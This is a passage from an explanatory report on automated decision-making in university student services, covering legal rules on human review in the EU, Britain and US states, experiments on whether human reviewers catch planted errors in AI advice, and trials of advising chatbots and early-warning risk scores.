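The rules are stricter for sensitive data, which include information about health. If a significant decision rests even partly on such data, software may not make it alone unless the person concerned has explicitly consented or the decision meets a narrow test of legal basis and substantial public interest. This matters in counselling and disability services, where most files contain health data, and it could matter in financial aid too. If software used the whole of Dana's letter to set her award, it might be processing information about her mental health. The aid office would then need to involve a person in the decision or meet one of the exceptions.

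The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. It does not define the phrase, but it requires anyone applying it to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. This raises a question similar to the one in SCHUFA, although that EU ruling does not bind British courts. The same section sets a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions fall outside the rules if a human had an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them. Since Parliament used different words for everyone else, a university would be unwise to assume that an "approve" button counts as meaningful involvement.

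The ICO's guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), gives more detail, but the regulator published it on 31 March 2026 as a draft for consultation. According to Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance*, the draft gives "decision" a broad meaning. That could cover the order of a queue. For recruitment, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, the law requires a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has authority to change the outcome. The same would presumably apply to decisions about a grant or an accommodation.

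*ADM impact assessment* (2026), which the ICO produced for its draft, refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The government can issue regulations specifying which arrangements count as meaningful human involvement, so a university's present procedure might not qualify later.

### United States: no federal right, and a new law in Colorado

Congress has not passed a general law on automated decisions, and National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* says its efforts to regulate AI "have sputtered". Federal law does reserve some individual decisions for people, such as professional judgment in financial aid. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) lets students inspect their education records and ask for corrections, but a correction does not entitle them to a new decision.

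Federal guidance cannot create a right to human review. In November 2024 the Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights published examples of AI use in education that might be discriminatory. Such guidance explains how the office reads existing civil rights laws, which bind universities that receive federal money whether or not a later administration keeps the guidance. In July 2025 the department told grant recipients that they could spend federal funds on AI, including for college and career advising, if they followed existing law.

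Colorado has gone furthest. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces the state's 2024 AI law, which never took effect, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers consequential decisions in fields that include education, lending, health care and public benefits. Its duties apply when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in such a decision and affects its outcome. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) stresses that a person's involvement does not remove these duties. This is the main difference from GDPR Article 22 and the British rules, whose restrictions do not apply to a real human decision.

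Colorado's attorney general has had to work out how to tell when an output affected a decision. Draft rules that the attorney general's department proposed in October 2026 would presume that a score influenced the outcome if the decision-maker saw it and the decision matched it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). The organisation could try to prove otherwise. Under this rule, an aid office would not gain much by arguing that its officer would have refused the student anyway.

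A student who receives an adverse decision can ask for "meaningful human review", and Colorado defines the term more fully than the EU or Britain does. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not default to the system's output. She also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose and limits, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. Under this definition, Dana's reviewer would have to read the letter and the employer's notice.

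The right has serious limits. Organisations must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a standard that fits a university hardship fund poorly. The department has since adopted final rules on when an organisation can decline a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. The Act excludes fraud prevention, and it exempts health providers covered by the federal health privacy law from nearly all of these duties. It also excludes routine student support, routing and customer service triage, unless they materially influence a consequential decision. A university could therefore argue that sorting its queue is only routing, while a student who waited six weeks could reply that her place in the queue determined her access to help.

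The Act applies to any "person doing business in Colorado" and does not exempt non-profit organisations or public bodies as such. It does not define "person", so a public university might dispute that it is covered. Legislators seem to have expected the Act to cover public education, since it contains special provisions for institutions under FERPA and mentions complaints to school districts. The attorney general's department seems to read the Act broadly enough to include student aid. One example in its August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), involves an institution reducing or ending a student's scholarship. Another provision of that draft would require an organisation that bases an adverse decision on a risk score to tell the person the score and the data behind it.

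The provisions for FERPA institutions may weaken this right, however. A university can rely on its existing procedures for records and appeals if students have a reasonable way to request corrections and, where applicable, reconsideration. But the law's next paragraph does not require it to set up a separate process if it already has a "correction or human review and reconsideration process" for FERPA. Read literally, the "or" might let a university offer only corrections, which would not help a student whose data are accurate but whose circumstances the model did not account for.

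Enforcement is uncertain too. Students cannot sue under the Act, and only the attorney general can enforce its disclosure and review duties. *Colorado legislature again amends landmark AI law*, from the US privacy group EPIC, criticises these limits and the number of exemptions. The AI company xAI has challenged the Act in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI had 28 days from the adoption of the final rules in November 2026 to ask for an injunction, and that a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Universities may therefore have legal duties from January that the attorney general cannot yet enforce.

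California's privacy regulations on automated decisions cover education, and businesses must follow them from 1 January 2027. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. To stay outside them, a business needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The underlying privacy law applies to businesses run for profit, so it can cover a large for-profit college but not public or non-profit universities.

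### How far the law settles the dispute

Most of these laws permit some form of the exceptions view. Britain allows it for most decisions that do not involve sensitive data, and Colorado lets software decide as long as people can ask for a review. GDPR Article 22 and the British limits on health data best support the human-decision view. The proof-first view has the least legal support, since none of these laws requires a university to show that its reviewers catch errors. That omission matters if Green is right about reviewers. A ruling on a score that an institution calculates for its own use would clarify the law in the EU, as would final ICO guidance in Britain.

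| Jurisdiction | Trigger | What the person must be able to do | What the student can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR | A solely automated decision with a significant effect, including a score on which others draw strongly | Consider all the relevant data and change the decision | An explanation; in most cases human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
| EU, AI Act (from 2 December 2027) | Use of a system listed as high-risk | Understand, disregard, reverse or stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias | Notice that the system is in use; an explanation of its role in an adverse decision |
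| United Kingdom | A significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | Influence the decision before it takes effect and change the outcome (a reading of the law for recruitment) | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the decision |
| Colorado (from 1 January 2027) | An output that materially influences a consequential decision, even if a person decides | Weigh primary evidence, understand the output's main factors and limits, and override it | Notice, reasons and correction of data; human review where commercially reasonable |
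| California (from 1 January 2027; for-profit businesses only) | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision | Interpret the output, analyse other relevant information and change the decision | Notice, an explanation, and in many cases an opt-out or a human appeal |
| United States, federal | No general trigger | No general standard | Access to education records and a request to correct them |

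## Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Laws that call for human involvement assume that a capable person will notice when software is wrong. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested part of that assumption in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would stop a biased system from discriminating.

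First, 528 members of the public stood in for applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a borrowed sum to give back to the lender. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" model left out gender and nationality. The professionals then chose between pairs of applicants 12 times, either alone or with advice from one of the models. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they picked had performed.

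EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination". The study compared professionals working alone with others who used either a fair AI model or a generic one that strongly favoured men. The researchers warned those using the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as their colleagues followed the fair one. Professionals working alone tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model it turned into discrimination against women. The generic model also tilted choices against Italians.

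Yet the professionals often rejected the models' advice. Even when a model gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by following either model throughout. They did not reject the discriminatory part of the advice, though, so a university that judged its reviewers by how often they override would have been wrongly reassured.

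The professionals saw only the facts about each applicant that the generic model saw, so they had no way to learn that it had misjudged someone. Adding up numbers is also very different from doing a job. Discrimination is hard to spot in a single pair of applicants because it shows only across many choices.

### Wrong advice in single cases

Researchers test whether reviewers notice individual mistakes by planting errors in the advice. The study closest to student services is *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). It tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for benefits, on 45 difficult questions about California's food assistance programme. A control group of 31 answered unaided. The other 94 saw a suggested answer with each question, presented as a chatbot's. The researchers had fixed in advance which suggestions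 were wrong, so that their accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%.

Caseworkers who had chatbot suggestions got 70% of the questions right, against 49% in the control group. But a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, and it did the most damage on easy questions, which caseworkers usually got right unaided. On these questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy by about 10 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 45, so a chatbot would have to be right about 81% of the time to do more good than harm. That threshold is rough because it comes from just four questions. On hard questions, where staff knew little, a chatbot that was right only a fifth of the time would have helped.

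The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, which is practically none. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, whatever the quality. They also turned down good advice. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so the caseworkers could check suggestions only against memory. Over a third of them failed an attention check. An aid officer can consult the federal handbook, and would be better placed to catch mistakes if she did.

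Doctors have also accepted wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from a simulated AI product. The researchers made its first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility.

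| Reviewers | Wrong suggestions | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits caseworkers, all difficulty levels | Up to 21 of 45 | 38% (no suggestion) | About 19% |
| Benefits caseworkers, easy questions | As above | 75% (no suggestion) | About 30% |
| Physicians | 3 of 6 | 84.9% (all suggestions correct) | 73.3% (average over all six cases) |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 12 of 40 | 79.7% (correct suggestion) | 19.8% |
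| Very experienced radiologists | 12 of 40 | 82.3% (correct suggestion) | 45.5% |

The physicians' result looks milder than the others partly because it averages over three cases in which the advice was sound. After adjustment, the two groups differed by 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. Every physician had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done better without it.

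Reviewers seem to be much better at catching mistakes when they can compare the output with something. According to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be especially hard to find, because a reviewer has to notice what is missing.

### Child-welfare screeners who overrode wrong scores

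The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from an accidental fault in a real service. In Allegheny County, in the United States, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from administrative records. If the model scores a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, the case is labelled a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who wants to close it needs a supervisor's approval.

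For a time, the database queries behind the score returned zeros in place of real entries, so the system displayed some scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the call workers had seen and the actions they had taken. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

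Call workers sent 66% of all cases labelled "mandatory" for investigation, but only 57% of those labelled so by mistake. They were more likely to override a wrong label, but still followed it more often than not. They did better when the score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests that the call workers' concern was justified.

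The screeners had information that the model lacked. They had heard the caller's account, which was not among the model's inputs, and they could open the county's records and see the correct entries where the model had received zeros. They had also learned to screen calls before the score existed, so they knew how to read those records without it.

These advantages also limit the finding. In this study a "mistaken" score is one that differs from what the model would have calculated from the right data, and staff could find that data on file. When a model has the right data and still predicts badly, the file may contain nothing that reveals the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues also wonder what would have happened if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score. Staff might have discovered the fault, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records. An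 aid officer who reads a summary of Dana's letter might likewise trust the summary and not open the letter.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers weaker support from another working service. In its trial, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's reports from those of physicians who didn't, and they took this as evidence that the physicians were not simply adopting the reports' content. But nobody had planted errors, so the trial does not show that the physicians would have caught one. The notes may also have been similar because the physicians paid the reports little attention.

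### Whether a person and a score do better together

A reviewer can spoil a correct output as well as fix a wrong one, so it matters how well the person and the AI perform together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with AI to people working alone, and to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. It reported the differences as Hedges' g, which uses standard deviations so that results from different tests can be compared.

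People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64. They fell 0.23 short of the better of the two, and 0.27 short when the task was to choose among set options. Much depended on who was stronger alone. When the people were, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was, adding a person brought performance down by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

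| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have no basis for choosing which advice to reject.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the exercise for generative AI, pooling 420 papers that AI agents found, read and coded. People with generative AI outperform people alone by 0.53 but fall 0.35 short of the better of people alone or AI alone, so the newer systems have not removed the shortfall. A 2024 trial recounted in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* also found a shortfall. Physicians with a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning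 score of 76% and physicians without one had 74%, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

The 2024 analysis included only three experiments in which people and AI did separate parts of a task, too few to support a conclusion. In the update, combinations with some division of labour do better on both comparisons. This is an association, and the experiments also differed in other ways. The shortfall is based on 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most studies never tested the AI alone. The team also checked its automated pipeline by hand on just 30 papers at each stage.

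In student services, a university needs to know how well its staff and its software each perform alone. If advisers predict withdrawal less accurately than the software, having them second-guess it will probably make the predictions worse. Advisers may still be much better than the software at finding out why a student is struggling.

### Why errors get through

Automation bias takes two forms: errors of commission, in which the reviewer acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Most of the planted-error trials measure errors of commission. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, and that explanations do not consistently help and can increase trust in wrong advice. In the 2026 meta-analysis, however, explanations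 were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Both findings could be true, because an explanation that makes people accept more advice, right or wrong, will raise their average score if most of the advice is right. The bias can also be reduced. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* found that accuracy ratings from other models raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points.

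Selective agreement differs in that the reviewer follows advice that matches what she already believes and rejects the rest. Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier research on officials who trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgment, and they conclude that their own participants behaved similarly. Their data support a more modest claim, that the professionals' preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without AI. That is still enough to undermine a fair system, because reviewers can reintroduce their own bias when they override it. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention research on bail in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, but they found no such racial difference among the call workers in Allegheny County.

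Errors that are rare cause a problem of their own. Suppose that a share *e* of the software's outputs is wrong, that the reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones, and that she mistakenly changes a share *w* of the correct ones. Review then improves accuracy only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*.

If software gets 20 of 1,000 aid files wrong, an officer who corrects half of those errors but also changes 3% of the 980 correct results will fix 10 files and introduce about 29 new errors, raising the total from 20 to 39. If 300 files had been wrong, the same officer would have fixed 150 and introduced 21 new errors. Experiments with many planted errors can therefore make review look more worthwhile than it would be with accurate software.

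People reject correct advice often enough to matter. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US military academy with the general public, both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. US judges also frequently depart from algorithmic recommendations, typically for the worse, according to Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Reviewers may also pay less attention when errors are rare, since an officer who has approved 200 sound results has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. None of these experiments isolates that effect. The caseworkers' agreement did not vary with the chatbot's quality, but they answered only 45 questions, while a real officer reviews files for years.

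De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research showing that time pressure increases reliance on software. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had psychologists and computer scientists check an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Reviewers with more time can also miss mistakes. The physicians in Pakistan had over 12 minutes per case and still followed wrong suggestions.

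The prospect of blame can lead a reviewer to defer to the software or to examine the decision more closely. She has to explain an override that turns out to be wrong, but if she follows the software she can blame it. In follow-up interviews, the hiring and lending professionals put their employer's interests above their own view of what was fair and asked for guidance on when to override. But *Computer Says No* (2021) cites earlier research showing that people examine a decision more thoroughly when they expect to answer for it. In Allegheny County, staff overrode about a third of the "mandatory" labels even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. These studies did not vary the penalty for overriding, so its effect remains a plausible guess.

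The slowest mechanism is loss of skill. A reviewer who no longer makes decisions unaided may lose the ability to tell when the software is wrong, and a new recruit may never acquire it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether call workers hired after the tool's introduction would do as well as those who had trained without it. Their data can't answer that, and Vaccaro and colleagues say their own estimates don't establish what happens to skills over time. When the advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the beginners, which suggests that experience helps reviewers catch errors. But among the caseworkers, years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy. The possible effect of inexperience matters in financial aid, where many counsellors are new to their posts.

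### What carries over to student services

Aid officers are most like the benefits caseworkers, since both apply complicated eligibility rules to people's circumstances under time pressure. But the caseworkers cover a dozen or more programmes, and only 4% were very familiar with the questions they faced. Aid officers specialise, so they would find more of their questions easy. If the result on easy questions holds, they would gain less from a chatbot than the caseworkers did and lose more when it is wrong.

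A financial aid officer who checks a figure against a tax form is more like the call workers in Allegheny County, who could open the original record. The comparison doesn't fit professional judgment, where two careful officers may reasonably award different amounts. Because there is no single right answer in these cases, selective agreement is a bigger worry than missed errors. An officer might accept a suggested award for a family she finds deserving and question the same amount for another family.

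The medical trials give counsellors reason for caution when judging written cases. A physician reading a vignette cannot question the patient, but a counsellor can talk to the student and get information that the software may lack. She loses that advantage if she relies on the software to decide whom she meets. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* predicts errors of both commission and omission in psychological practice, but its main evidence comes from physicians. Checking a draft note of a session is more promising, since the counsellor was there, though she may still not notice that the draft leaves out a remark about self-harm.

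Disability advisers have no close counterpart in this research. An adviser learns facts that no form contains when she works out an accommodation with a student, so the Allegheny result may apply if they talk before she looks at the software's recommendation. The hiring experiment is also relevant, because an adviser who doubts that some conditions are real could override a fair recommendation for students who have them. Whether advisers do this, and how often, is unknown.

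The effect sizes do not carry over to any of the three services because they depend on how many errors the researchers planted, how hard the questions were, and whether participants could look things up. The direction of the effect is more dependable, since wrong advice made people less accurate in every trial with planted errors.

The evidence favours the proof-first view. Reviewers corrected a good part of the software's errors in one setting but adopted most of them in others, so a university cannot assume that its own reviewers will catch enough errors. The evidence gives some support to the human-decision view where staff have independent information, the skill to use it and the authority to act on it. The finding that people often make a better system worse can support the exceptions view, but only for tasks on which the software has been shown to be better.

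### The missing trial

A trial with planted errors in a working student service would settle whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes. The caseworker project came close. Nava, which built the chatbot used in that study, also ran a 14-week pilot in which staff used it at work, but the wrong answers were confined to the separate test with hypothetical clients. According to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, use of the chatbot tended to decline during the pilot, which a one-off test could not have shown.

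In an aid office, researchers could randomly assign files to three arrangements: an officer working unaided, an officer with the software's output and the full file, and an officer with only the output and a summary. They would also record what the software would have decided alone. A second team that knew where the errors were would correct them before any letter went out. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought it unethical to study wrong scores in a randomised field trial. This safeguard answers much of that objection in financial aid, where a short delay usually does little harm. The trial should count both the errors officers caught and the correct results they changed by mistake.

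A study measuring the share of planted errors that aid officers catch would have to be large. Estimating that share to within about 10 percentage points requires roughly 100 planted errors in each oversight arrangement. If errors are planted in a realistic 2% of files, each arrangement needs 5,000 files, and more if a few officers handle most of them. Most aid offices are small, so several universities would have to take part.

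To test whether counselling centre staff catch wrong risk labels, researchers could add invented referrals with false "low risk" labels to the queue, if the staff agree in advance, and record how long each one waits before somebody questions its label. The referrals should be invented because nobody could justify putting a false "low risk" label on a real student who may be in danger, even for an hour.

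## Advising: whether chatbots and risk scores help students

Software that makes mistakes can still be worth having if students do better with it than without it. Researchers have tested this in advising by randomly assigning some students a chatbot, or a more attentive adviser with early alerts, and comparing their enrolment, grades or graduation with other students'. Chatbots have produced small gains on specific tasks. A large trial of alert-led advising at 11 universities found no average effect on graduation, although one university did much better than the rest.

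### How an advising chatbot prompts, answers and escalates

Georgia State University, a large public university in Atlanta, has worked on chatbots since 2016 with outside researchers and the technology company Mainstay. *Let's Chat* (Meyer, Page and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for two large online courses, American government and microeconomics. Unlike a generative chatbot, this version does not compose new text.

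The chatbot usually starts the conversation. It sends each student two or three texts a week, using data from the course gradebook. On Mondays, students who have missed an assignment get a different message than those who are up to date. Students who have not taken an online exam get a reminder. Other texts encourage students or point them to tutoring.

Students can text back at any hour. The software compares the question with a bank of stored answers, sends the closest match and estimates how likely the match is to be right. When that probability is low, the question goes to the course's teaching assistant. The assistant replies, and the reply goes into the bank.

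Escalation here depends on the chatbot's own confidence estimate, so wrong answers with high estimates are not escalated. In a pilot, the chatbot often mistook questions about coursework deadlines for questions about university deadlines, such as the FAFSA deadline. In the trials, teaching assistants read every answer daily, including those with high confidence estimates. After the pilot, this usually took them less than two hours a week.

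One exchange shows why the reading was useful. A student texted that the university had dropped them from the course over unpaid tuition. The chatbot immediately gave a reasonable answer, a link to the financial services office. The teaching assistant then offered access to the online textbook so that the student would not fall behind while sorting out the bill. An office that escalated only low-confidence matches would probably not have made that offer.

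### Small gains at Georgia State

The first trial, in the summer of 2016, dealt with "summer melt", in which students accept a university place but never turn up. Researchers randomly assigned 7,489 admitted students to receive either texts from a chatbot named Pounce or only the usual communications. Pounce used university records to remind students only about tasks they had not finished, such as filing the FAFSA or sending a final school transcript. It started with about 250 stored answers and emailed questions it could not answer to admissions staff.

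Among the 1,948 students who had already committed to Georgia State, those with Pounce were 3.3 percentage points more likely to enrol on time, which reduced summer melt by about a fifth. Pounce made essentially no difference to students who had not committed, many of whom had probably chosen another university. Earlier programmes had achieved similar gains with human counsellors, but a counsellor could look after only 40 to 60 students individually, or about 200 with automated texts. Pounce needed much less staff time. Meyer and colleagues report a later trial in which chatbot messages also helped enrolled students with tasks such as clearing registration holds and reapplying for aid.

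Passing a course takes months of work, so it was less clear that texts would help. Between autumn 2021 and spring 2023, Meyer and colleagues randomly assigned 2,483 students in the two online courses to have the course chatbot or not. Both groups still received their instructors' emails and texts from the university's general chatbot, so the trial measured the effect of adding a second chatbot.

| Outcome | Without the course chatbot | Estimated change with it |
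|---|---|---|
| Grade of A or B | 61% | 4 points higher |
| Average final grade | 71.1 | 1.8 higher (not significant) |
| Grade of D or F, or withdrawal | 19% | 2 points lower (not significant) |

Even the first result is fairly weak. After correction for the number of outcomes tested, its p-value is 0.09, which meets the researchers' 10% threshold but not the more usual 5%. The estimate has also fallen since an earlier version of *Let's Chat*, in which Meyer, Page and colleagues (2023) put the gain at five to six points and reported that fewer students dropped the course. The effect on dropping the course no longer appears in the combined results.

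Women taking microeconomics gained the most, with final grades seven points higher than those of women without the chatbot. Men's grades did not change. The government course had no comparable gap between women and men, so it is unclear whether women would benefit more than men in other courses.

The chatbot may have worked mainly as a reminder service. About half the students who had it never texted back. Attendance at tutoring, which the messages recommended, rose by about two percentage points from a very low base. Students who replied finished with clearly higher grades, but this may be because keen students are more likely to reply. The benefit did not extend to grades in students' other courses.

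These trials are weak evidence about generative chatbots. Georgia Tech reports that 66% of students with access to Jill Watson, a course assistant that uses ChatGPT to word its replies, got an A, compared with 62% of those without. It also reports that the assistant's accuracy on test questions ranged from 75% to 97%, depending on the source material. An error rate of one in four would be far too high for questions about degree requirements or financial aid.

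### Activity counts from Hawaii

The University of Hawaii uses chatbots on all ten of its campuses, a much larger scale than the course trials. Maui Now's *ʻThanks dawg’* gives figures for August to December 2025 from a report by the vendor, EdSights. Students sent 72,089 texts. The chatbots answered 4,294 questions without staff, made 5,554 automatic referrals to university resources, and flagged 2,533 students for staff to follow up. Some students told the chatbots they felt overwhelmed, which may call for a counsellor rather than an adviser.

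These numbers measure activity. They don't show whether it helped anyone pass a course or stay enrolled, or how many of the 4,294 answers were right. University officials say the chatbots saved staff about 357 hours. That is almost exactly five minutes per question, so the total looks like an assumed five minutes multiplied by the number of questions.

The chatbots also create work by flagging students for staff to follow up. If staff spent more than about eight and a half minutes on each flagged student, the follow-up would take more time than the chatbots saved. That could still be worthwhile, since some of these students might never have asked for help. Flags rose further relative to questions answered in early 2026, when, according to Maui Now's *AI chatbots help UH students reach academic success*, the chatbots flagged 1,924 students and answered just over 1,900 questions without staff.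 To judge the service, the university would need to know how many flagged students its staff reached, what staff did for them, and how similar students who weren't flagged fared.

### From past records to an adviser's list

An early-warning model helps staff decide whom to contact. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani, 2025) describes one at Massey University in New Zealand, trained on 250,000 past student records to predict who will complete a qualification. The strongest predictors include the student's programme, recent failed courses and withdrawals, study load and past grades. The model also uses daily activity on the university's learning site, such as pages viewed and assignments submitted.

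Every day, the model estimates each current student's probability of completing. A central support team uses this estimate, along with other information, to decide whom to email, text or ring. The support ranges from a brief nudge to academic guidance or a referral. Most students in the evaluation had just one recorded case of support.

Susnjak and colleagues' model predicts completion. They report an accuracy of 82%, a precision of 83% and a recall of 94%, and conclude that the model is good at finding students at risk. If the recall figure refers to completion, however, it means that the model recognised 94% of the students who completed. The three figures would then imply that about 300 of every 1,000 students did not complete, and that the model wrongly expected about 135 of those 300 to complete.

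### Alert-led advising at 11 universities

Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS) was a randomised trial at 11 large US public universities. *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports on 10,037 students six years after they enrolled. All were low-income or first-generation college students. About half received the usual advising. The rest also had dedicated advisers, most of whom started with no more than 150 students. These advisers went through a degree plan with each student and got in touch when an alert suggested the student was going off course. Ten universities ran the programme for three years, and Georgia State ran it for six.

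In both groups, 70% of students graduated. With about 5,000 students in each group, the trial could probably have detected an average gain of three percentage points. The share who had graduated or were still enrolled was 77% with the usual advising and 76% with the programme, a difference that could be due to chance.

Earlier reports had been more encouraging. *Proactive Advising*, published by the University Innovation Alliance, the group of universities behind the trial, claimed positive results on five campuses as of autumn 2019, three of them statistically significant. But *Long term follow up of a randomized controlled trial*, a summary from Arnold Ventures, one of the funders, reported that the programme had no effect on graduation or persistence after four years.

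Georgia State was the exception. There, 68% of students in the programme graduated, compared with 61% of the others. The gain came from Black students, whose graduation rate was 70% with the programme and 55% without it.

The evaluation's significant results could be due to chance. The evaluators tested two outcomes at each of 11 universities and counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 10% of the time. With 22 tests, about two should be significant even if the programme did nothing. They found two, the higher graduation rate at Georgia State and a lower persistence rate at the University of California, Riverside. The Georgia State result is easier to believe because its p-value was 0.018 and the university had years of experience with this kind of advising, better alert tools and twice as long to run the programme.

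Other universities had trouble delivering the programme. A few had no working alert system for the first half, and at some others, advisers had to search the data themselves. Eight universities kept each student's departmental adviser and added a second one, which confused some students. At four universities, between a third and half of the students had still not met their new adviser in person after two years. Rossman and colleagues think these problems, along with the pandemic, probably explain why the programme had no effect on average.

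MAAPS tested smaller caseloads, degree planning and alerts together, so neither Georgia State's gain nor the poorer results elsewhere can be attributed to the alerts alone. Students in the programme were more satisfied with their advising, though only about one in ten answered the surveys. Satisfaction rose without any average gain in graduation, so the students' thank-you messages quoted by Maui Now are poor evidence that Hawaii's chatbots improve results.

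### How far to trust Massey's evaluation

Massey's evaluation is more favourable. Susnjak and colleagues matched 1,859 students who received support between 2022 and 2024 with unsupported students in the same programmes who had similar scores in the month before the support. In the year of support, the supported students failed 0.78 fewer courses on average (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 1.34). They also seemed to pass more courses and progress faster towards their qualification, but these differences were not statistically significant.

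Staff had chosen whom to support, so the two groups may have differed in ways the data do not capture. Matching on the score partly addresses this. Students who quietly stop studying soon get low scores, so the researchers could avoid comparing supported students with those who had in effect already left. They also calculate that the result for failed courses would hold even if a hidden factor multiplied a student's odds of getting support by about 2.5.

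However, another result suggests the groups were unequal before the support began. Over their whole time at the university, supported students had failed 3.6 fewer courses than their matches. Only about 0.8 of that difference arose in the year of support. Most of the rest must have come earlier, since just 78 students had support in more than one year. The support cannot have caused that earlier lead, and whatever did may also have helped these students in the year of support. The lead author also developed the model, so an independent evaluation would be more convincing.

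Even if the benefit is real, the study shows the value of contacting students, not of using a score to choose them, because the supported and unsupported students all had scores. The same is true of a stronger study that Susnjak and colleagues cite. Herodotou and colleagues (2020) randomly chose some students with a predicted 31–40% chance of completing to receive motivational contact, and more of the contacted students stayed enrolled. A simple rule, such as phoning everyone who failed a course last term, might have found many of the same students.

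### When a false prediction changes a student's degree

An adviser can use a low score as a reason to offer help or as a reason to suggest an easier degree. Suppose Amir, an engineering student, failed calculus while caring for his father. The model's data include the grade but not the reason, and the model gives him a 30% chance of finishing. His adviser tells him that students with his record often do better in business, so he switches and graduates on time. The university records this as a successful intervention, but nobody can know whether he would also have finished his engineering degree.

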